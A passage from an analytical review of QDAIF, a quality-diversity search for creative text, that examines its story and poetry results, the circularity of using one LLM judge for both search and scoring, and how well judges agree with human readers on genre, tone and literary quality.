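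QDAIF had a significantly higher QD score than all four baselines on all four grids. It averaged 84.09 out of 100 on the grid with both story axes; the paper shows most of the other scores only in charts. Random search did worst overall. It keeps every text as a possible example, so weak texts enter later prompts and lead to more weak texts.

Quality-only search did not significantly beat the fixed and shuffled prompts, and often did worse on genre. Its quality scores rose during the run, but its texts drifted towards the same phrases and style, so they filled few cells.

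QDAIF also often found the text with the highest quality score, especially for opinions and story endings, but quality-only search did so more often than QDAIF on the two-axis grid. Mouret and Clune used neural networks to test the idea that variety helps a search find its best single solution. These results only partly support that idea, and they rely on the judge's own scores.

How well QDAIF fills a grid depends heavily on the axis. The researchers tried five more axes for stories, with one run each. The QD score was 19.6 out of 20 for "hero spy" versus "hero politician", 18.9 for historical versus science fiction, 17.7 for adult versus child readers, 16.6 for third-person versus first-person narration, and 12.7 for poetic versus formal tone. Many cells at the poetic end stayed empty, and one elite there had a quality score of 0.12. The researchers suspect that the prose of the example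 stories limited the generator.

### Poems

In the poetry experiments, GPT-4 both generated and judged the poems. The grid had 25 cells and a maximum QD score of 250. Each method ran for 200 rounds, and the researchers repeated each run three times.

| Method | Instruction to GPT-4 | QD score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | write a poem of award-winning quality | 76 | 67–85 |
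| Rewriting the seed alone | write a poem inspired by the seed poem, in a different genre and tone | 99 | 72–117 |
| QDAIF | the same instruction, applied to a poem from the archive | 130 | 118–145 |

The paper reports that QDAIF's lead is significant at *p* ≤ 0.05 on the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the rank order of the runs. With three runs per method, there are 20 ways to order the two methods' runs, so the smallest possible one-sided *p*-value is 1/20. It occurs only when every run of one method beats every run of the other. The reported result is therefore not very strong evidence, even though it is the strongest that three runs per method can give.

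Most of QDAIF's lead probably comes from filling more cells. If the average elite scores 8, the middle of the range for the printed poems, a QD score of 130 corresponds to about 16 filled cells, 99 to about 12, and 76 to nine or ten. Plain requests never mention genre or tone, so they do little to prompt variation in either. Rewriting the seed alone is the more informative baseline because it uses the same instruction as QDAIF and lacks only the archive. The archive added 31 points, or roughly four cells.

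QDAIF still left some cells empty, including some for limericks. The researchers therefore tried a guided version, which picks a genre and a tone at random in each round and tells GPT-4 to rewrite the parent poem to match, for example as a dark limerick. This version could fill the whole grid, but so could a baseline that used no archive or parent poems and just asked for a poem of award-winning quality in a given genre and tone. The two had about the same QD score.

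With the March 2023 version of GPT-4, the guided search left three cells of the grid empty, fewer than direct requests did. This advantage disappeared with the June 2023 version. If the labels are known in advance and the generator follows instructions well, asking for each combination is enough to fill the grid, and 2026 models should handle such requests even better.

Unlike poems requested directly, poems from the guided search build on earlier ones. The "fields of green waves" in the seed poem became "verdant, somber seas" in a dark hymn, and later poems reworked the image again. This continuity could help someone who wants variations on a draft, but the QD score doesn't measure it.

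None of the story baselines prompted the model directly for a specific kind of story, such as a horror story with a happy ending. The 13-billion-parameter generator was built to continue text, so it might have handled such a request badly. A current model would not have that problem, and nobody knows how much of QDAIF's lead on stories would remain against one prompted this way.

### One judge steers the search and computes the score

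The judge that guides QDAIF's search also supplies the QD score, so the comparison with the baselines is circular. This favors QDAIF even if its writing is no better.

One advantage QDAIF has over a fixed prompt comes from the axes. A fixed prompt contains no information about which kinds of story the grid covers, while QDAIF draws its examples from every kind it has found. In one experiment, Bradley and colleagues steered QDAIF by genre alone or by ending alone, then scored the results on the grid with both axes. Adding the other axis halfway through the run raised the QD scores significantly and brought the search close to one that had used both from the start. The algorithm, generator and judge were the same throughout. This advantage is legitimate, because steering by the right axes is the purpose of the method, but it makes a win over baselines that lack the axes much less surprising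 than it sounds.

QDAIF's other advantage comes from the judge's errors. The judge might, for example, overrate stories that contain the word "suspicious". The fixed prompt would produce some of these by chance, and they would win their cells when the judge scored them. QDAIF would also put them into later prompts, which would lead to more stories of the same kind, so the error would raise its QD score more than the fixed prompt's.

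The researchers also tested baselines that use the axes. One was novelty search, which adds a text to its pool of examples if the text's position on the judge's axes is far enough from those of its 15 nearest neighbours. Another version also required a quality score of at least 0.8. QDAIF did better overall across the grids, though on the two-axis grid the version with the quality threshold came within QDAIF's range late in the run. These comparisons are fairer than the one with the fixed prompt, and they suggest that keeping the best text in each cell helps beyond knowing the axes, but the judge still computes all the scores.

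One way to avoid this problem is to measure variety without the judge. The paper does this only for a programming task, in which QDAIF and a plain-request baseline each wrote 100 programs to sort a list. Their QD scores were close, at 47 and 43 out of 90, and each filled six of nine cells. But the type of sorting algorithm can be identified from the code, and 53 of QDAIF's programs used something other than bubble sort, compared with 5 of the baseline's. The QD scores barely reflected this large difference. However, QDAIF's prompt included an instruction to use a different approach from the parent program's, and that instruction may have contributed as much to the difference as the archive did.

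### How the researchers tested the texts on readers

The independent check for opinions and stories was a study in which human readers evaluated 28 sets of five texts. Of these, 24 came from the four baselines and four versions of QDAIF, which each supplied one set of opinions, one of stories sorted by genre and one of stories sorted by ending. The other four came from searches for opinions that used embedding similarity instead of the prompted judge.

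Six annotators, who were co-authors of the paper and selected colleagues, produced 280 annotations, with two people reading each text independently. They saw the texts and the instructions, but not which method had produced each text. They rated each text from 1 to 5 for flow, plot, repetition and fit to the topic, and gave it one of three labels, such as horror, romance or neither.

The researchers took the run with the median QD score from each method's five runs. They picked the elites in cells 0, 6, 9, 13 and 19 of that run's archive to cover the axis from end to end. If one of these cells was empty, they used the nearest filled one.

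The *human QD score* combines the ratings and the labels. For each annotator, it takes the average rating of the texts under each label, adds up the three averages and divides by the maximum of 15:

human QD score = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃) / 15

A label that an annotator never used counts as 0, and the published score is the mean over the two annotators. In QDAIF's set of opinions, for example, the annotators agreed on all five labels. The two negative opinions had average ratings of 4.0 and 3.5, the neutral one had 2.5, and the two positive ones had 3.5 and 2.5. The averages by label are therefore 3.75, 2.5 and 3.0, which add up to 9.25. Dividing by 15 gives a score of 0.617.

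The next table gives the human QD score for each method, with the average rating in brackets. "QDAIF" here is the standard version, which starts from seed texts.

| Method | Opinions | Stories by genre | Stories by ending | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 1.000 (5.0) | 0.650 (3.4) | 0.650 (4.0) | 0.767 (4.133) |
| Shuffled prompt | 0.728 (3.6) | 0.861 (4.3) | 0.500 (2.6) | 0.696 (3.500) |
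| Random search | 0.600 (3.6) | 0.683 (3.4) | 0.533 (2.9) | 0.606 (3.300) |
| Quality-only search | 0.750 (3.8) | 0.600 (2.9) | 0.600 (3.9) | 0.650 (3.533) |
| QDAIF | 0.617 (3.2) | 0.767 (3.7) | 0.933 (4.8) | 0.772 (3.900) |

A different method came first in each column. On opinions, both annotators gave all five texts from the fixed prompt the top rating. QDAIF's texts had the lowest average rating of the five methods, although its QD score from the judge was significantly higher than the other methods'. Several of QDAIF's texts repeat the same sentence with small changes. The judge and the annotators were rating different things, since the judge was asked only whether an opinion text was on topic, while the annotators' instructions mentioned repetition.

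The fixed prompt also benefited from its examples. Its output stayed close to the seed texts in style and length, and in some runs it copied whole passages from them. The annotators rated each text on its own, so copying did not lower the ratings.

QDAIF did very well on endings, with an average rating of 4.8. The shuffled prompt did best on genre. None of the four baselines filled the cell at the horror end of the axis, so their sets contained a story from a less extreme cell instead. QDAIF filled it with the story about the "spook" who plans to make a stew from a politician's organs. Both annotators gave that story a 2. The fixed prompt's replacement, a story from three cells away about a politician who is secretly a vampire, averaged 3.5.

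QDAIF lost marks for reaching a cell that the other methods could not, and the human QD score didn't penalise those methods for leaving it empty. But a reader browsing the archive for a frightening story would have found a poor one there.

### How much fifteen texts per method can show

Bradley and colleagues describe QDAIF as competitive with or better than the baselines in the human study. "Competitive" is fair, but the data cannot support the claim that QDAIF was better than the fixed-prompt baseline.

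QDAIF leads the fixed prompt by 0.005 in human QD score, and changing one annotator's label for one story would reverse that lead. In the story, which is from the fixed prompt's set sorted by ending, a spy who has seduced a politician's wife gets caught in the act. One annotator called the ending tragic. The other called it neutral and found no tragic endings in the set, so one of the three labels counted as 0. The published ratings imply that this annotator's score for the set was 0.567. A "tragic" label would have raised it to 0.800 and the fixed prompt's overall average from 0.767 to 0.806.

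Comparing the fixed and shuffled prompts gives another indication of how noisy the scores are. Both prompts contain the same three examples and differ only in whether the order changes. The fixed prompt scores higher by 0.272 on opinions and 0.150 on endings, but lower by 0.211 on genre. The paper takes the overall gap as a sign that language models are sensitive to the order of examples. They are, but if order were the main cause, the fixed prompt probably wouldn't do better on endings and worse on genre, since both sets of stories were written from the same seed texts. Chance is the simpler explanation, and if it can move a score by 0.2, it can also produce most of the differences in the table.

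The ratings are also inconclusive. The fixed prompt's average is 0.23 points higher than QDAIF's, but the standard error of that difference, calculated from the published ratings, is about 0.34 points if we treat the 15 texts per method as independent. The data are therefore compatible with QDAIF's texts being anything from almost a point worse to nearly half a point better. A study would need roughly 250 texts per method to detect a true difference of 0.23 points four times out of five. These figures are optimistic because the five texts in a set come from one run and often resemble each other.

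A more recent paper, *CreativeInstruct* (2026), had the same problem. Three annotators compared sets of five short stories from two models, on prompts that GPT-5 had written for 50 topics. The paper measures their agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.720 for creativity and 0.417 for diversity, but below chance for quality, at −0.167. The researchers dropped quality from the human comparison and relied on automatic measures instead.

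The study of QDAIF does contain one more consistent result. The researchers ran four versions of the opinion search twice, once with the prompted judge and once with embedding similarity in its place. The prompted judge led to a higher human QD score in all four pairs:

| Version of the search | Embedding similarity | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no seed texts | 0.242 | 0.350 |
| Standard, seed texts | 0.308 | 0.617 |
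| One example replaced at a time, no seed texts | 0.417 | 0.833 |
| One example replaced at a time, seed texts | 0.500 | 0.739 |

The average ratings show the same pattern, with a gap of more than one point in three of the pairs. The sample is small and covers only one topic, but it reasonably supports the claim that a prompted judge from 2023 was a better guide than the similarity scores it replaced.

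A further test on genre compared generators of three sizes. The average human rating rose from 3.43 for the 13-billion-parameter model to 3.60 at 30 billion parameters and 4.03 at 70 billion. The judge's QD score did not rise with size and was lowest for the largest generator. Readers seem to have noticed better writing that the QD score did not reflect, though the samples were again small. Giving the judge eight labelled examples for its genre question also raised the average human rating to 4.03, and giving it two lowered the rating to 3.10, even though that question has no direct effect on quality. Some of the variation in all these averages is probably noise.

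### Later experiments

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the story or poetry experiments with a judge from 2025 or 2026. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) comes closest. It used QDAIF as a baseline for a new method, on 300 story prompts, with 30 runs per method and a budget of 500 evaluations. Llama-3-70B generated the stories, and GPT-4, which predates 2025, judged their coherence, fluency and relevance.

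The grid's axes, however, were computed features, such as readability, formality and the position of a text's embedding. QDAIF normally uses the judge for the axes too, so the experiment is only a partial test of it. Using computed features also removes part of the circularity. The table includes self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the texts share. It is lower for more varied texts and can be computed without a judge or a grid.

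| Method | QD score | Coverage | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 36.4 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Choosing good but dissimilar texts from many samples | 40.1 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| QDAIF | 44.8 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| The new method | 63.3 | 0.52 | 0.28 |

QDAIF's texts share fewer word sequences with one another than texts from either kind of sampling do. This is the best available evidence that their variety is not just an artefact of the judge's labels, although texts with different wording can still tell similar stories. QDAIF's QD score is 12% higher than that of choosing from many samples, which is a modest gain for a method that needs an archive and a search.

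Dividing a QD score by its coverage gives a number proportional to the average quality score of the elites. This number is about 140 for plain sampling, 129 for choosing from many samples and 121 for QDAIF. By GPT-4's scores, QDAIF's average elite was therefore slightly worse, and its higher total came from filling more cells. People in the 2023 human study also rated the fixed prompt's texts slightly higher than QDAIF's. One likely reason is that the additional cells are harder to write for. Guo and colleagues' new method, which evolves numerical inputs that steer the generator, has by far the highest QD score. But it was designed around the axes that define the grid, so its lead may partly reflect that design, as QDAIF's may have in 2023.

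*Evolve to Inspire* (2025) describes a failed attempt to use QDAIF for images. In early tests, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-VL rated generated images for quality and placed them on axes such as style and level of detail. Their answers were not consistent or nuanced enough to guide the search, and the researchers also found it hard to choose suitable axes. Judging images is a different task from judging stories, so the failure is little evidence about text, but it illustrates that QDAIF depends on a judge that is competent in the medium.

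Other papers use only parts of the approach. *QD-Rec* (2026) builds archives of recommendations and has a language model decide whether each new entry differs enough from its nearest neighbours. The archives kept growing, but the average distance between entries changed little after about the first 100 evaluations because new entries were filling in a region that the archive already covered. *StorySpark* (2026) applies evolutionary search to story premises. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) has a judge sort stories into nine genres, three styles and three tones, much as QDAIF would, but it uses the labels to reward a model for quality and diversity rather than to fill an archive.

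## How far judges and people agree on genre, tone and sentiment

In the QDAIF study, the judge and a human reader gave a text the same label 73% of the time, as often as two readers did. A small open model from 2025 does about as well on the genre and tone of short stories. But these averages can hide cells where the judge is usually wrong. If only 1% of texts belong in a cell, a judge that labels 95% of all texts correctly can still be wrong about most of the texts it puts in that cell.

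### Three measures of agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of texts to which two raters give the same label. It depends heavily on how common each label is. If readers call 90 out of 100 stories romances, a judge that always answers "romance" agrees with them on 90% of the stories.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random, each in their usual proportions. We find pₑ by multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding the products. For the judge that always answers "romance", pₑ is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, the same as pₒ, so kappa is 0.

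*KoAGE* (2026), a study of newly coined Korean words, reports that Claude Opus 5 matched the human label 80.3% of the time when sorting 300 words by how speakers had formed them. Each of the four classes had 75 words, so guessing would match 25% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.803 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.74.

Kappa can be low for a very rare label even when judges agree on almost every text. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), three language models checked whether written explanations of literary judgements mentioned fit with a genre or style. Their kappa was 0.40, but AC1, a chance-corrected measure that is less sensitive to lopsided labels, was 0.96. These values are consistent with the models agreeing on about 96% of the explanations and only about 3% mentioning the criterion. The models would then have agreed that it was absent from almost all the explanations, but often disagreed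 about which ones mentioned it. Those disagreements matter more for an archive, because a cell contains the texts to which the judge assigns the label.

A third measure compares the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used this standard to test 54 judges on a task outside creative writing. Three people labelled each of 1,994 items, and the average kappa between them was 0.801. Of the 54 judges, 27 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, or better. "Human-level" in this sense means that the judge differs from a reader no more than another reader would, so the standard is easier to meet when readers often disagree.

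### How often QDAIF's judge matched readers

Bradley and colleagues grouped the 20 cells of each axis into three categories to compare the judge's labels with those of the two people who read each text. For genre, cells 0 to 8 counted as horror, 9 and 10 as neutral, and 11 to 19 as romance.

The judge matched a reader's label 73% of the time. It matched both readers on 82% of the texts they labeled the same way, and on 95% of those where the shared label was not neutral.

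Kappa depends on how common each label was. The researchers took most of their texts from cells 0, 6, 9, 13 and 19, so the judge's labels were split roughly 40/20/40. If the readers used the labels in the same proportions, pₑ is 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.36, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about 0.58. This is just short of what researchers conventionally call substantial agreement. The assumption about the readers makes little difference, since kappa would be 0.55 if they never chose neutral and 0.61 if they chose it for half the texts.

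The 95% figure applies only to the easiest texts, but the published results for the 24 sets with a prompted judge allow a rough estimate for the harder ones. The two readers agreed on 88 of the 120 texts, and the judge matched their shared label on about 72 of those. Only about 24 of the 120 texts came from the neutral cells, which limits how often the judge can have matched the readers on "neutral". Given this limit and the 95% figure, the judge matched at most about two-thirds of the texts both readers called neutral.

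This weakness is unsurprising, because readers could choose "neutral" as a third option, but the judge had to answer with one of two words. The judge's rating counted as neutral if the probability was between 0.2 and 0.8.

On the 32 texts where the readers disagreed, the judge's label matched one reader's about 30 times, so most of these texts were probably borderline. Bradley and colleagues describe such cases from cells 6 and 13, where one reader chose neutral and the other chose the label nearer to the judge's.

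### The average hides differences between the axes

The figures for the judge and the readers are both 73%, but they are averages over three axes with quite different results. The next table adds up the published results by axis. Its last column gives the highest agreement any judge could have reached. A judge gives each text one label, so when two readers disagree, it can match only one of them.

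| Axis | Judge matches a reader | Two readers match | Highest possible for a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of opinions | 58 of 80 (73%) | 34 of 40 (85%) | 93% |
| Genre of stories | 57 of 80 (71%) | 31 of 40 (78%) | 89% |
| Ending of stories | 59 of 80 (74%) | 23 of 40 (58%) | 79% |
| All three | 174 of 240 (73%) | 88 of 120 (73%) | 87% |

The judge came within about five points of the maximum on endings. It looks better than the readers there mainly because the readers often disagreed about whether an ending was happy, tragic or neither. The readers agreed much more often on sentiment, where the judge fell 20 points short of the maximum.

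Agreement on sentiment was lower than expected. Sentiment should be the easiest of the three, given the judge's 96% accuracy on film reviews, but those reviews were either positive or negative, while the opinions included texts from the middle of the axis. The shortfall probably comes more from those texts than from confusion between praise and complaint.

The samples are too small to compare search methods on this measure. Among the five main methods, agreement was highest for texts from standard QDAIF, at 0.833, or 25 matches in 30 annotations (95% interval roughly 0.66 to 0.93). The fixed prompt had one match fewer, for an agreement of 0.800. Even the lowest figure, 0.633 for quality-only search, has an interval that overlaps QDAIF's. These intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the 30 annotations as independent when they cover only 15 texts.

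Across four versions of the opinion search, the prompted judge matched readers on 31 of 40 annotations, and embedding similarity, which it replaced, matched them on 27. These counts don't show that the prompted judge was clearly better at placing texts, although it did lead to texts that readers rated much higher.

The readers, all co-authors or colleagues, may also have had a more uniform idea of "neutral" than the general public, so agreement with other readers could be lower.

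### Worked examples lowered agreement

When Bradley and colleagues put labelled examples in the prompt for the genre question, the judge's agreement with readers went down.

| Examples in the judge's prompt | Judge matches a reader | Average reader rating of the stories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 3.43 |
| Two | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| Four | 66.7% | 3.93 |
| Eight | 56.7% | 4.03 |

The percentages are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests 30 annotations per row. That is too few to compare the version with two examples to the one with eight. The three versions with examples matched readers on 52 of 90 annotations in total, while the version without examples matched them on 24 of 30. If the annotations are independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so adding examples probably does reduce agreement.

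Most of the disagreement was over stories that the judge called romance and readers called horror or neutral. The examples may have pushed all the judge's answers towards "romance". Because the cell boundaries did not move, stories with little love in them would then have ended up on the romance side. The researchers did not test this, but they suggest that the order or wording of the examples may have mattered.

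The higher ratings with four and eight examples don't contradict this, because quality and genre are separate questions. A gripping thriller that the judge mislabels as romance can still get a 5 for quality. Higher quality ratings from readers are therefore no evidence that the labels are right, so anyone who changes the label prompt has to check the labels against readers again.

### Poems whose form anyone can check

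Readers can reasonably disagree about whether a story is horror, but not about how many lines a poem has. *Creative Data Generation* (2023), a review of research on generating text and poetry, gives the usual definitions of the haiku, the limerick and the Shakespearean sonnet, which all set a fixed number of lines. Ballads and hymns, the other two genres in QDAIF's poetry grid, have no fixed length.

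Bradley and colleagues print six poems from the three countable genres as examples of different quality ratings:

| GPT-4's label | GPT-4's rating | Lines in the poem | Lines in the standard form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark haiku | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Dark haiku | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Reflective limerick | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Reflective limerick | 9 | 25, in five verses | 5 |
| Romantic sonnet | 7 | 3 | 14 |
| Romantic sonnet | 9 | 12 | 14 |

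Half of the six hand-picked poems have the wrong number of lines. That sample can't be used to estimate an error rate, but it shows that the mistakes weren't limited to poems GPT-4 rated as weak.

GPT-4's "sonnet" label for a three-line poem is the hardest to defend, because it could have chosen "haiku", which is much closer in length. GPT-4 may have based the label more on the poem's subject than on its form, since the poem is about love, a traditional subject for sonnets.

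The 25-line limerick is more debatable because each of its verses is close to a limerick. But GPT-4 did not label such poems consistently. The researchers found that some of the hymns with several five-line verses had come from requests for limericks.

Despite these errors, GPT-4 could meet some requirements of poetic forms in its own writing. Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, collected 5,700 poems from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 24 forms and styles. They found that the models, especially GPT-4, could write poems of the right length for sonnets, villanelles (19 lines) and sestinas (39 lines). A model that can write in a named form may still fail to identify the form of a finished poem.

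The labels in the table date from 2023, and a current model may make fewer such mistakes. Even so, a program can count the lines of every poem with very little computation and reject a three-line poem as a sonnet, though it can't confirm that a fourteen-line poem is one. Tone can't be checked by counting, and syllables are harder to count than lines. The haiku rated 9, for example, begins "Sea's emerald heart sighs", which has five or six syllables depending on how one pronounces "emerald".

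### When few texts belong in a cell

MAP-Elites tries to fill every cell, including those for unusual combinations such as a dark limerick. Even with a good judge, most of the texts placed in such cells can be misclassified.

Suppose a search generates 10,000 texts and 1% of them belong in a particular cell. The judge recognises 90% of those that belong and wrongly puts 5% of the others there.

| | Judge files it in the cell | Judge files it elsewhere | Total |
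|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs in the cell | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Belongs elsewhere | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 texts filed in the cell (about 15%) belong there. The judge's raw agreement with the true labels is still 95%, because it is right about nearly all of the texts that belong elsewhere. Kappa is 0.25, which is a better indication that the judge's labels for this cell are unreliable.

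If the judge recognised every text that belongs in the cell, the share of its filings that are correct would rise only from 15% to 17%. If it wrongly filed 0.5% of the texts that don't belong, instead of 5%, that share would rise to 65%. For a rare cell, rejecting texts that don't belong therefore matters much more than finding every text that does. The problem shrinks quickly as the cell becomes less rare. If 10% of texts belonged there, the original judge would be right about 67% of those it filed in the cell.

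MAP-Elites keeps only the text with the highest quality score in each cell, so the chance that the cell's elite belongs there may be higher or lower than 15%. It will be lower if unusual texts are harder to write well, because a polished reflective limerick that the judge mistakes for a dark one would score higher than a clumsy limerick that really is dark.

A random sample is a poor way to detect this problem, since 100 random texts would include on average only one that belongs in the cell. It is better to sample texts from each cell and ask readers whether they belong there. QDAIF's human study came fairly close to this by taking elites from five places along each axis. But it tested only whether a text was in the right one of three broad groups, not whether the story in cell 0 was more frightening than the one in cell 6.

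Agreement between people can vary just as much by category. For *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026), two people sorted 600 sentences from stories by how they treat space and setting. They agreed on 79.2% of the sentences (kappa 0.74), but kappa for single categories ranged from 0.65 to 0.82. In the weakest category, at least one person chose the label for 127 sentences, and both chose it for only 54% of those. An archive needs agreement figures like these for each cell, or at least for each label.

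### Judges of 2025 and 2026

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, from October 2026, contains the closest recent test. The study trains a model and does not run MAP-Elites, but its judge, the small open model Gemma-3-12b, also sorts stories by genre, style and tone. People labelled 100 stories to check the judge's labels.

The paper's headline figures are 89.9% agreement between the judge and people and 91.6% between people. Both averages include simple checks, such as whether a story is complete, on which people almost always agree. The figures for the three axes are lower:

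| Axis | Labels | Judge and people agree | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | 9 | 82.7% | 80.6% |
| Tone | 3 | 81.7% | 84.6% |
| Style | 3 | 91.7% | 89.3% |
| Average | | 85.4% | 84.8% |

By this measure, the judge is about as good as another person. With 100 stories, the 95% interval for genre is roughly 74% to 89%, so differences of two or three points between the columns could easily be due to chance.

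The study does not report kappa, which depends on how common each genre was. If all nine were equally common, kappa for genre would be about 0.81. If one genre accounted for 60% of the stories and the others for 5% each, it would be 0.72. The shares were probably uneven, because before training, the models' ten stories for the same prompt covered only about two of the nine genres. In a sample of 100, the rarer genres may have had only a few stories each, too few to show whether the judge can identify them.

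The researchers note that the comparison also favours the judge. The judge's figures measure agreement with the combined label from several people, while the human figures measure agreement between individuals. Combining labels removes some of the quirks of individual raters.

*Spoiler Alert* (2026) shows how much a judge's measured agreement with people can rise when cases that people disagree on are left out. In a test on tension in stories, kappa was 0.395 between people and 0.257 between the judge and individual people, a gap of about 0.14. When the judge was compared with the majority label instead, the gap shrank to about 0.03. But the majority label existed only where two people agreed, which left out 177 of 600 cases, probably the hardest ones. Leaving out such cases also explains QDAIF's rise in agreement from 73% to 82%.

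Judges have trouble with some labels that people find fairly clear. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) tested two judges on 100 generated narratives that four people had labelled. For the status of the characters, the judges' kappas with the majority label were 0.68 and 0.73, similar to the 0.71 among people. For the choice of main character, the judges' kappas were 0.53 and 0.51, compared with 0.68 among people. This weakness could affect QDAIF's axis for endings, which depends on who the protagonist is.

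Comparing two judges with each other is a poor substitute for asking people. In *KoAGE*, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 sol each matched the human labels about 80% of the time but matched each other 89% of the time. If their errors had been independent and spread evenly over the wrong labels, they would have matched each other only about 65% of the time. They therefore tended to make the same mistakes on the same words. Judges that sort stories may well share mistakes too.

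### Judging a set is a different task

All of these tests concern the label for a single text, and QDAIF gives its judge only one story at a time. A reader who looks at five stories together may notice that they share a plot or a style, even if each has a different label.

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), GPT-4o directly rated the diversity of whole sets of sentences, presented in pairs, and people chose the more diverse set in each pair. GPT-4o agreed with the people 80.6% of the time. Guessing would give about 50% agreement, so this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.6. Unlike the people, GPT-4o was sensitive to the order of the sets.

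*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) provides weaker evidence of agreement between a model judge and people than its description suggests. The paper introduces DQO, a training method that rewards a model for varied answers. GPT-4o-mini and human participants compared a DQO-trained model's answers with a baseline's on 18 prompts, scoring each comparison from 0 to 1. The paper describes the two sets of scores as highly correlated, but the correlation calculated from the published scores is only about 0.41. With 18 prompts, that is compatible with anything from no correlation to a strong one. GPT-4o-mini and the participants both favoured DQO on 16 prompts, but the participants favoured it on 17, so a judge that always chose DQO would have agreed with the participants slightly more often.

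The human evaluation in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* allows a more direct comparison between single labels and whole sets. Three people rated sets of five stories for quality and diversity on a scale from 1 to 5. The sets covered 30 prompts and three training methods: DQO, DDPO (an earlier method) and DivLM (the paper's own). The judge-based score in the table combines variety in genre, style and tone with variety in names.

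| Method | Diversity from the judge's labels (0 to 1) | Readers' diversity rating | Readers' quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQO | 0.380 | 2.82 | 4.01 |
| DDPO | 0.638 | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| DivLM | 0.705 | 3.87 | 4.02 |

The two measures of diversity rank the methods in the same order but place DDPO differently. It is 79% of the way from DQO to DivLM according to the judge's labels, but only 12% according to the readers.

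The researchers suggest that readers are reluctant to call a set diverse when the stories are bad. DDPO's stories were very bad, and the judge considered fewer than 2% of them complete. The stories may also have resembled each other in ways the labels don't record. Readers also give some parts of a text more weight than others. In *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025), people comparing sets of texts tended to ignore identical openings and judge by what came afterwards, while the automatic measure counted the openings too.

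Poor labelling is unlikely to explain the whole gap for DDPO, because the same judge had agreed with people on genre, tone and style about as often as people agreed with each other. A search can therefore place each story as well as a person would and still overestimate how varied readers find the collection.

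## How far judges and people agree on literary quality

Language-model judges can usually tell a bad text from a decent one, but they are much worse at ranking good texts. Late in a MAP-Elites run, the judge mostly has to compare good texts, because each new text must beat the one that already holds its cell. Readers also disagree about good texts, so a judge that disagrees with a particular reader isn't always wrong.

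### Agreement fades among the highest scores

Bradley and colleagues grouped the texts from their human study by the judge's quality score and averaged the readers' ratings in each group. The ratings generally rose with the score, but the two were no longer correlated for scores between 0.995 and 1. The researchers suggest that readers may have preferred some texts with slightly lower scores.

That range covers only 0.5% of the scale but a good share of the texts, because the researchers chose ranges that each held a similar number. A score of 0.995 means odds of 199 to 1 in favour of "yes", and 0.999 means odds of 999 to 1, so the judge's odds could rise fivefold within this range without any improvement that readers noticed.

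The researchers suspect that some searches found phrasings that the judge overrates. But the judge also scored opinion pieces only on whether they were on topic, while the readers answered a different question.

Some weakening at the top would also occur with a judge that had no special blind spot there, because a correlation depends on how much the texts differ. If the correlation over all texts is *r*, the correlation within a group of high-scoring texts is roughly

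*r′* = *r* · *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² · *u*²)

Here *u* is the standard deviation of the judge's scores within the group, divided by their standard deviation over all texts. Suppose *r* is 0.6 and both scores and ratings follow bell curves. Among the 10% of texts with the highest scores, *u* is 0.41 and the correlation falls to 0.29. Among the top 1%, the correlation is 0.23. It falls because these texts differ less in score, while the readers' ratings are as noisy as before. In this study, two readers of the same text differed by 0.9 points on average on the five-point scale, by two points in 15% of cases and by three in 5%.

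A further test could separate these explanations by using texts from a fixed prompt, which no search has pushed towards high scores from the judge. Among the highest-scoring of these texts, the judge's scores should still track readers' ratings if the search is the cause, but the correlation should weaken if the narrow range is the cause. In either case, a good correlation over all texts is weak evidence that the judge can pick the better of two strong candidates for the same cell, because much of the correlation comes from easy comparisons between good and bad texts.

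### A judge that gave AI stories full marks

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which a judge rated stories by current models. The experiment used 100 stories that people had posted on a Reddit forum for writing prompts and 100 model-written stories of 200 to 500 words, 20 each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A group of 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who had written them. They gave 441 sets of ratings, or about two per story.

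The judge was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model that had written none of the stories. It rated the stories blind, one quality at a time, and repeated the process three times. The table shows average ratings for seven of the eleven qualities.

| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
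| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
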